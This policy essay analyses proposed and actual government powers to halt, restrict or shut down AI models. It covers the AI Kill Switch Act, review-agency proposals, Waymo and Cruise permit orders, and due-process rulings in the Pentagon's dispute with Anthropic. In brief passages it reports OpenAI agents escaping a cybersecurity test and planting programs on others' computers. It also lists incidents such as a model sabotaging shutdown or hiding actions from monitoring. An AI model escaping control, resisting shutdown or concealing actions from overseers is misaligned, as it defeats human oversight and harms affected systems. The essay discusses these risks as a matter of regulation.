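The ranking is rough because it depends on who bears the burden. A halt to training may set a developer back by months without immediately affecting its customers, while a shutdown can interrupt a hospital's work within the hour.

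A required fix can be hard to verify because a developer can block the exact wording of a known attack and leave the weakness in place. Anthropic's 99% success rate for its new classifier covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so an evaluator would need to test other techniques too. It would also have to count the harmless requests that the new safeguard blocks. Otherwise, the developer could pass by making the model refuse almost everything.

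Limits on who may use a model work only if the developer knows who its users are. Officials can avoid the trouble that the nationality limit caused in June by choosing a limit the developer can enforce. They could base it on which organisations the developer has already verified, or restrict one ability of the model instead of one group of people.

An order to stop training is the hardest to check. Developers train a model partly by letting it attempt tasks and adjusting it based on the results, so from outside, a training run can look like ordinary use on the same chips. An inspector would need to see what each computing job was for, and would probably need to talk to the staff who started it.

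### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed American plan for such orders is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July. Congress has not passed it. It would apply to a company that runs a covered model, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered model is one that took more than $100 million worth of computing power, at cloud prices, to develop. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

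The secretary of homeland security would hold the powers and use them through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the department. CISA would update the definitions of covered companies and models within 90 days and every year after that.

CISA would also write a rule requiring each covered company to keep the technical means to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no law now guarantees that companies can do this. When writing the rule, CISA would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version, but it would not have to adopt them.

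The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Press coverage described the power as reaching systems capable of catastrophic harm, but the text requires an event as well as a capability. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
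- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Unintended conduct counts only if it causes harm. The other grounds don't require harm, and they are broad enough that a model that hid a trivial mistake from monitoring software would seem to qualify. The main limit is that the response must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

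All four grounds exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems, and it would be hard to apply to that breach. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they escaped, so the company could argue that the exclusion applied. The secretary could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill also covers only models that a company makes available to others, and OpenAI had never offered anyone the prototype that did most of the damage.

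The bill would probably not have authorised an order against Fable 5 in June either. The model hid nothing from its developer, and there is no public evidence that anyone used the technique described in Amazon's report to cause harm, so an agency with only this power would have had to wait for an attack.

A developer that receives an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. CISA would verify compliance through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The secretary would also have to report the determination and the actions ordered to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.

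The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If CISA did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review it. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so an order would last until the secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside.

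A company that lacks the required shutdown capability could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that defies an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The export restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Defying an order for that long could cost:

18 days × $20 million a day = $360 million

The penalty for lacking a shutdown capability for the same period could reach $36 million. CISA would first have to offer a hearing and weigh factors such as good faith and earlier violations, so these figures are maximums.

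Even the higher penalty, $7.3 billion a year, may be too small to deter the largest developers, because a company that earned more than that from one model would lose less by paying than by obeying. The bill therefore also allows the attorney general to sue. A court can then order the company to comply, and executives who defy that order risk punishment for contempt.

### Rasser's 72-hour review

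Martijn Rasser, a technology policy specialist and former executive at two AI startups, proposes a review agency that could act before any harm occurs. The agency, described in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), would be built from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and would examine new frontier models in the 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would test the finding, and the agency would have to publish or file a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

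Rasser matches the order to the danger. For a narrow jailbreak, the order would require a patch and monitoring. A model that gave moderate help to people with harmful aims would stay available on condition of narrower access and fuller logs. A dangerous ability behind safeguards that users could bypass would justify temporary restrictions and controlled access. An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

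The two sides in June would still have disagreed about whether Fable 5 had a narrow jailbreak or a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards. But less would have depended on the answer, since neither would have led directly to a worldwide shutdown. The deadlines alone would have made little difference, because officials lifted the restrictions well before a 30-day determination would have been due.

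Skeptics doubt that anyone can review a frontier model in 72 hours when developers spend months testing their own. Rasser replies that the agency would only have to check one specific claim against results from its pre-release review. The center has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five large developers. Rasser's answer is good for a model the agency has already tested, but weaker for a foreign model that nobody submitted or one the developer has changed substantially since the review. The center also has only about 30 staff, and Rasser cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it would need about $84 million a year to be properly equipped.

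Rasser's plan and the Kill Switch Act differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. Under the bill the order continues, so a harmless model could stay offline because nobody reviewed it. Rasser's plan lets the order lapse, which could return a dangerous model to use because an overworked agency missed a deadline. An expiring order seems the better default, because officials who still believe the model is dangerous can be expected to act, and the deadline makes them write down why. A developer that holds the evidence could delay handing it over until the order expires, so the one exception should be that a court can extend the order in that case.

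Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government throughout. But officials could avoid a new procedure if they could still use an older law with fewer conditions. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the government is acting under powers never designed for frontier AI and giving the company no due process. It calls this a serious problem and wants Congress to legislate as soon as possible. To solve the problem, Congress would also have to specify in the new statute when officials may no longer use export law against a model.

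### Amodei's speed limit

Two days before the June order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wanted mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. On November 30, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would cover how developers build models as well as how they release them. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a way to control the pace of frontier development. The law would let the government block training that was too risky. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

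The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. A developer that trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it in research on the next one. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days and will delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

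Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a delay of release, because the public can see whether a model is on sale but not whether it is helping with research inside the company. Amodei proposes giving the embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could check which model wrote a piece of training code, for instance, but a regulator would still have to act on what they reported.

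Some critics consider the plan much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise inadequate and imagines that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. The longer waits that Amodei proposes to require by law would total 12 to 18 months over six generations, a more serious delay, though developers could spend it on other work that speeds up the next model.

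Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even this would not be enough. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects that making such systems safe will take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter, the group wants the United States to pause research, show China that it is serious, and try to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. The disagreement is mostly about how long safety research will take, which an agency could not settle by testing a model.

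### The House proposals

On November 19, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy published an outline of a bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. Officials could impose civil penalties and would have "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Unlike the Kill Switch Act, this wording would let officials act before an incident. The sponsors promised due process, but they were still collecting comments and had not released the bill's text, so it was not yet clear how long an order would last or what evidence it would need.

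The FRONTIER Act of July uses a stricter phrase, "imminent catastrophic risk", as the ground for an emergency order. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines this as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. An attack that disabled a few hospitals might count as a serious danger under the November outline but fall short of a catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum *LessWrong*, welcomes the act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but complains that the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events".

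The sponsors of the November outline would let states adopt stronger protections. But a September draft from Senate negotiators would override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the June order, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). People who make this charge usually mean that a leading company is asking for rules that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Anthropic already does some of what Amodei wants the law to require, so complying would cost it less.

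The speed limit would be a poor way to protect leading companies from competition. It applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would restrain the leader most and let others catch up. Audits and embedded evaluators are more likely to favor large companies, because they cost a small company about as much as a large one. Congress could exempt small developers, as the Kill Switch Act does with its $500 million threshold, but the few companies above the threshold could still come to dominate the agency that writes their tests.

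Rasser responds to fears of capture by arguing that the present system, in which a competitor's private report could set off the June order, is worse. The new agency would have leaders with fixed and staggered terms, rules against conflicts of interest, and a budget from Congress instead of fees from industry. It would also have to publish unclassified findings. Fixed terms would offer little protection after *Slaughter*, so the published findings are the stronger safeguard. A favor to one company is harder to hide when the agency must explain its decision.

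In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations made a different objection to the industry's role. They want the government to set binding standards, because a company that writes its own can keep them weak. That demand is compatible with much of Amodei's plan. It also shows that critics of Sacks and critics of Amodei sometimes agree, since both groups distrust rules that developers write for themselves.

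### California's restrictions on driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already gives orders of this kind to companies that run AI systems. A 2012 law, section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code, required the DMV to regulate the testing and use of self-driving cars. A company needs a permit to put driverless cars on public roads, and the DMV can restrict or suspend that permit.

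On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, a sister company of Google, from operating cars without a human driver on the state's freeways. The restriction covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Three of them had entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic.

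KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. TechCrunch reported in June that Waymo was recalling nearly 4,000 cars to stop them from driving into highway construction zones. Cars kept entering these zones, so the repair either did not cover every situation or did not work. An agency checking a repaired AI model faces the same difficulty, because a fix can pass every test officials think of and still fail in a setting they did not consider.

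The November restriction has no end date. Waymo knows what it must fix, and the restriction will stay in place until it shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then went further than the order required. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it also withdrew from freeways in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

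Under the narrow order, Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. A wider ban might have caused more injuries than it prevented. Waymo's own analysis found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A low average crash rate does not excuse a specific danger to road workers, but it is a reason to restrict only the driving that causes the danger.

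The department acted more severely against Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had first shown them video that ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown them the whole recording. The company could still test cars with a human driver on board.

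California's regulations let a company demand a hearing after a suspension, and the company can challenge the final decision in state court. Cruise had to satisfy the department's conditions to get its driverless permits back, but General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained them.

The department has two advantages that an AI agency might lack. Companies need its permits, which gives it a simple means of control, whereas an American developer needs no permit to release a model. Compliance with its orders is also easy to check, since anyone can see a driverless car on a freeway.

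### Where orders stop working

A shutdown order works best on a model that runs only on computers its developer controls. An AI agent may be active in many places, but it needs the model for each step of its work, so the developer can stop every agent at once by switching the model off. Programs that the agents have already planted on other people's computers will keep running, and someone will have to find and remove them.

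The order fails when the developer has published the weights. People can download them, run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Lieu acknowledged in an August interview that the Kill Switch Act as written would not affect such models. Companies cannot fix a model after its release, he explains, because "people just take them" and change what they want (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). CISA could extend the law to these models, since the bill directs the agency to consider how a company makes its weights available when updating the definitions. An official could then order a website to stop offering the file, which would slow its spread but would not affect existing copies. An order to delay release is therefore the last one that can fully work for downloadable models, so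 the agency has to test them before they are released.

Copies in other countries raise a similar problem even when nobody has published the weights. An American order can bind an American developer and cover the servers it rents abroad. It has little effect on a foreign company with no business in the United States, or on a foreign intelligence service that has stolen the weights. The Kill Switch Act would allow investigations abroad only where other laws permit them. Rasser hopes that allies will first recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and much later align their export controls. Countries that recognised one another's evaluations would not have to repeat them, but each would still have to issue its own order.

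Rules that begin at release may not cover models that a developer uses only internally, as OpenAI used its prototype. Delaying release can even increase the danger if the developer spends the time using the model, largely unobserved, to build a stronger one. The September coalition letter therefore calls for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. Amodei's waiting period would cover research use, but not other internal work such as the cybersecurity tests that went wrong in July.

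Finally, an order may succeed and still hurt people who depend on the model. Rasser notes that Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June shutdown, told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. The damage could be greater if a hospital used the model to sort urgent cases or an electricity company used it to watch for intruders.

The Kill Switch Act would require CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and require developers to warn users of an order as far as practicable. A warning helps little if the service stops an hour later. Moving customers to an earlier version is better, but their software may depend on abilities the older model lacks, and the developer needs enough computing power to run it for everyone. A law could require developers to keep an older version ready and essential services to practice switching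 to it. Otherwise, officials may hesitate to shut down a dangerous model because too many people would suffer, and the most widely used models would become the hardest to stop.

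## Notice and the right to be heard

In the United States, a developer's right to answer an accusation before losing a product comes from the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Companies count as persons for this purpose. Due process normally requires the government to give notice of what it plans to do and a chance to respond before it acts, though the details vary with the stakes and the urgency. In 2026, two federal courts considering the same dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company had received a fair hearing.

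### The Mathews test

Courts decide how much process the government owes by a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. Officials told George Eldridge that they thought his disability had ended and gave him time to reply in writing. He replied, and they stopped his payments anyway. Eldridge could have had a full hearing later, with back pay if he won, but he argued that the hearing had to come first. The Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

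- the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose and for how long;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far an additional safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay that the safeguard would cause.

Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials could cut off welfare payments. Welfare recipients might have nothing else to live on, whereas disability benefits were not based on need. Eldridge's case also depended mainly on medical reports, which an official can assess on paper.

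Put roughly, the government owes an extra safeguard when:

e × L > B

Here e is how much the safeguard reduces the chance of a mistake, L is the loss a mistake would cause, and B is the burden of the safeguard, including any harm during the delay. Judges do not calculate these amounts, but the inequality shows why no single procedure suits every case.

Evidence about an AI model resembles Eldridge's medical file, since it is mostly logs and test results. But Eldridge would have recovered his missed payments if he had won. A developer that wins a late hearing can put its model back on sale, but it generally cannot recover the lost revenue, because US law does not usually let a company collect damages from a federal agency for a mistaken regulatory order. An early hearing therefore matters more for the developer.

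### When the government may act first

In an emergency the government may act at once and hear objections later. The classic case is *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). City inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had gone putrid and demanded that the company hand them over to be destroyed. The company refused, and the city blocked deliveries in or out. The company argued that the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage, which left enough time for a hearing. The Supreme Court still let the city seize and destroy unfit food first. The owner was protected by its right to sue afterwards, when the people who had destroyed the food would have to convince a jury that it had been unfit to eat.

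*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) applied the same idea to a product that officials did not consider harmful in itself. The Food and Drug Administration had seized shipments of a vitamin supplement because it thought the accompanying booklet was misleading. The Court found it sufficient that officials needed probable cause and that each seizure led to a court case in which the seller could defend itself. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, objecting that the government could destroy a business with many simultaneous seizures before anyone had heard its defense.

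*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer model for AI. A federal law let inspectors stop a mine immediately if it endangered the public or threatened imminent and significant environmental harm. The Court upheld the law because it defined these dangers closely enough to limit inspectors' discretion, and because a mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. An order to stop mining also expired after 30 days unless the operator had received a hearing. The Court accepted that inspectors would sometimes be wrong, as happens in any such programme.

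In all three cases, a law told officials which danger justified immediate action, and someone else could soon review their judgement. An AI agency can meet both conditions. Shutting down a model is also easier to reverse than destroying poultry. But the Chicago inspectors risked having to pay for a mistake, while a federal official who wrongly shuts down a model faces little risk of that. Prompt review therefore has to provide more of the protection against mistakes.

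### What a company must see before the decision

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied these principles to a national security label in *Hesai Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense*, decided on August 18, 2026. Hesai is a Chinese company that makes lidar, the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use to map their surroundings. Congress requires the defense secretary to publish an annual list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States, and listed companies cannot receive certain government contracts and grants. The secretary listed Hesai in January 2024, and the company sued. In October the secretary withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one without first showing Hesai the evidence.

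The court first asked whether Hesai had lost anything the Constitution protects. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a company whose reputation has been damaged must also have lost a legal right or been broadly shut out of its trade. Hesai had lost the right to compete for government contracts on the same terms as everyone else, and it did not have to name a particular contract it wanted.

Before making the listing final, the secretary therefore had to give Hesai notice, the unclassified material on which the secretary planned to rely, and a chance to answer it, at least in writing. The court took this rule from earlier cases about groups that the State Department had labelled foreign terrorist organisations. The government can postpone these steps only by showing a "particularized" need, and a general appeal to national security is not enough. The Pentagon argued that a company with advance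 warning might conceal its ties to a foreign government. The court saw no reason to expect this from a publicly traded company that was already on the list. It contrasted Hesai's situation with a 1974 case in which officials could seize a yacht without warning because the owner might otherwise have moved or hidden it.

The Pentagon also argued that the missing notice had made no difference, because Hesai had not identified evidence that would have changed the outcome. The court refused to assume this, because Hesai had never had the chance to answer and nobody could know what the secretary would have decided if it had. The court sent the matter back so that Hesai could have the hearing it had missed.

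A formal danger finding about an American company's model would often pass the stigma-plus test, because it would label the product unsafe and, if an order followed, remove the company's right to sell it. Under *Hesai*, the developer should at least see the unclassified evidence and be able to answer in writing before the order, unless the agency can explain why this particular case cannot wait.

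### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in detail in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had vetted the company for 18 months and given it a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system can identify a target and launch a strike by itself.

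In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals court, makes the related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

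The Pentagon's doubts grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a recent sensitive military operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the later appeals court ruling. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin considered it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that the company did not object to that use.

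On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to apply the label and that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He added, "This decision is final."

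The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated March 2, Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic was notified by letter on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two statutes with different procedures

Hegseth used two laws at once. Section 3252 of Title 10 is the narrower one, according to the law firm Jones Walker, and Congress enacted it in 2011 to protect the defense industry's supply chain. Section 4713 of Title 41 dates from 2018 and applies across federal procurement.

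| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology |
| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Notice and a chance to respond first; an agency head who finds an "urgent national security interest" may delay both |
| Written findings | The exclusion is necessary, and milder measures are not reasonably available | The same |
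| Internal and political checks | Consultation with procurement officials; a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, under Pentagon rules; an explanation to congressional committees of the milder measures considered | The determination must specify which kinds of procurement action the agency may take |
| Where the company can sue | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

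Lin suggests that section 3252 does not require notice because Congress was thinking of hostile foreign suppliers, most of which have no due process rights. Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because each statute leads to a different court.

### Judge Lin's ruling

The case before Lin covered the section 3252 label, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. She temporarily blocked these measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, but objected to punishing the company and shutting it out of other work.

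Applying the *Mathews* test, she found that Anthropic had a large private interest at stake. The government had officially called it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work, which the company estimated would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The risk of error was also high, because Michael's memo rested on a misunderstanding. He had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, but the company cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake, but it did not see the memo until the lawsuit.

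The government then relied on a different danger, that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like hardware. This concern is serious because nobody can fully inspect what a large model has learned. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it, so there was time for a hearing before a future version was installed. She concluded that the government had not shown any urgency. The government could not claim a need for secrecy either, because it had filed its entire record publicly.

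She also found that the Pentagon had skipped the safeguards in section 3252. Michael had written the risk assessment, although Pentagon rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. The notices to Congress did not discuss milder measures.

### The retaliation findings

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin found all three. In his post, Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

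The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly, but Lin was not persuaded. The same restrictions had been in force for two years, and no one had recorded a security concern. Government lawyers had also written that they feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, so by their own account a signed contract would not have removed the risk. Hegseth had also threatened Anthropic with a law for companies essential to national security, only days before he declared the company a danger to national security.

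These findings also affect the value of a hearing, because a company gains little by presenting technical evidence to an official who is really objecting to what it told the newspapers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against interference with military procurement "during an active military conflict".

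On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the label by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and given the company a fair chance to contest it. They also found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. The dispute over the foreign operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

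Bot Mutiny sets out the majority's reasoning on notice. The Pentagon had invoked urgency to skip the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. On March 19 it sent Anthropic its supporting materials, Anthropic responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to change the decision. The majority considered that even if skipping advance notice was an error, it was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge". On the constitutional claim, it held that the need to move quickly allowed the hearing to come after the exclusion.

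Anthropic disputes that the Pentagon ever properly reconsidered the label. In June, Anthropic told the court that it had asked the Pentagon to rescind the label but had not begun a formal reconsideration, the legal news service MLex reported.

The majority found no retaliation. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

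Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over what counts as a supply chain risk. Section 4713 lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she read it to cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She thought the law was never meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying the secretary and becoming a national security threat. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but these passages mean the opposite.

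### Why the two courts disagreed

Most of the disagreement about whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk comes from differences between the two statutes. Section 3252 requires an adversary, while the newer section 4713 covers "any person", and the majority held that the person's motives do not matter under section 4713. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition.

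The differences between the statutes explain much less about the rulings on notice. Anthropic lost under the law that requires a hearing in advance and won under the one without that requirement. Neither law can reduce what the Constitution requires, so both courts were applying the same constitutional rule.

The records explain part of the difference. Lin was also reviewing two social media posts that reached far beyond the Pentagon and offered no way to reply. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only a formal exclusion from one department's supply chain, and the company had received documents and an answer to its objections, though both came late. The posts were also direct evidence of motive, contained in the very acts Lin was reviewing. But Michael's memo was central to both cases, and the judges read some of the same events differently. The majority treated Claude's refusals of government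 requests as evidence of risk. Lin noted that in one such case the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The remaining disagreement is about urgency, and Lin has the better argument. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and its negotiator was still trying to reach a deal the day after Hegseth signed the determination. The department could probably have waited a week for a written reply. The government can answer that the decision was still urgent despite the slow removal, because contractors might have kept building Claude into new systems during a war. A temporary freeze on new uses would have met that concern while Anthropic prepared its response.

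The finding of harmless error is also hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which a different panel of the same court had decided five weeks earlier. The cases differ because Hesai had received no hearing on its new listing and Anthropic had received a late one. But before Hegseth ruled on Anthropic's objections, he had publicly called the decision final and spent three months defending it in two courts. An official is less likely to change course at that stage than before any announcement. If courts treat a failed late hearing as proof that an early one would have been useless, agencies have little reason to hold early ones.

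Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it petitioned all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its complaint that an American company now gets "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". Anthropic also objected that Hegseth justified the urgency in a single sentence. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

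In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the section 4713 label remains in effect without the section 3252 label, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling bars the wider boycott.

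### Secret evidence

An agency sometimes has evidence that it cannot publish, such as an intercepted message. The *Hesai* rule covers only unclassified material, and in national security cases judges may read classified evidence without showing it to the company. The company then has to guess the basis of the accusation it must answer. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), a case about a charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, the Ninth Circuit held that the government should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence.

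Both methods suit AI cases. A large developer may already employ people with clearances, as Anthropic did. Keeping secrets from a developer is also harder to justify than keeping them from a suspected terrorist group, because the agency usually needs the developer's help. If officials know a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, they can keep it from the public, but they have to share it with the developer that must block it.

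The agency has better reason to withhold test questions it plans to use again, since a developer could train its next model to pass them. It could disclose a sample and let an outside expert check the rest. It may also need to conceal a whistleblower's name. But it should not be able to withhold details of a competitor's test merely because the competitor wants them kept confidential, since the developer cannot challenge the test without knowing how the competitor ran it.

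### A live attack and a disputed test

Two invented cases show how the *Mathews* factors lead to different procedures. In the first, thousands of copies of a model are breaking into hospital networks and causing $10 million of damage an hour. The agency is 90 percent sure it has identified the right model. At the $50 million a day calculated earlier, a three-day shutdown would cost the developer and its customers $150 million.

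Even a perfect hearing could save only the cost of a mistaken order, which on average is:

10% × $150 million = $15 million

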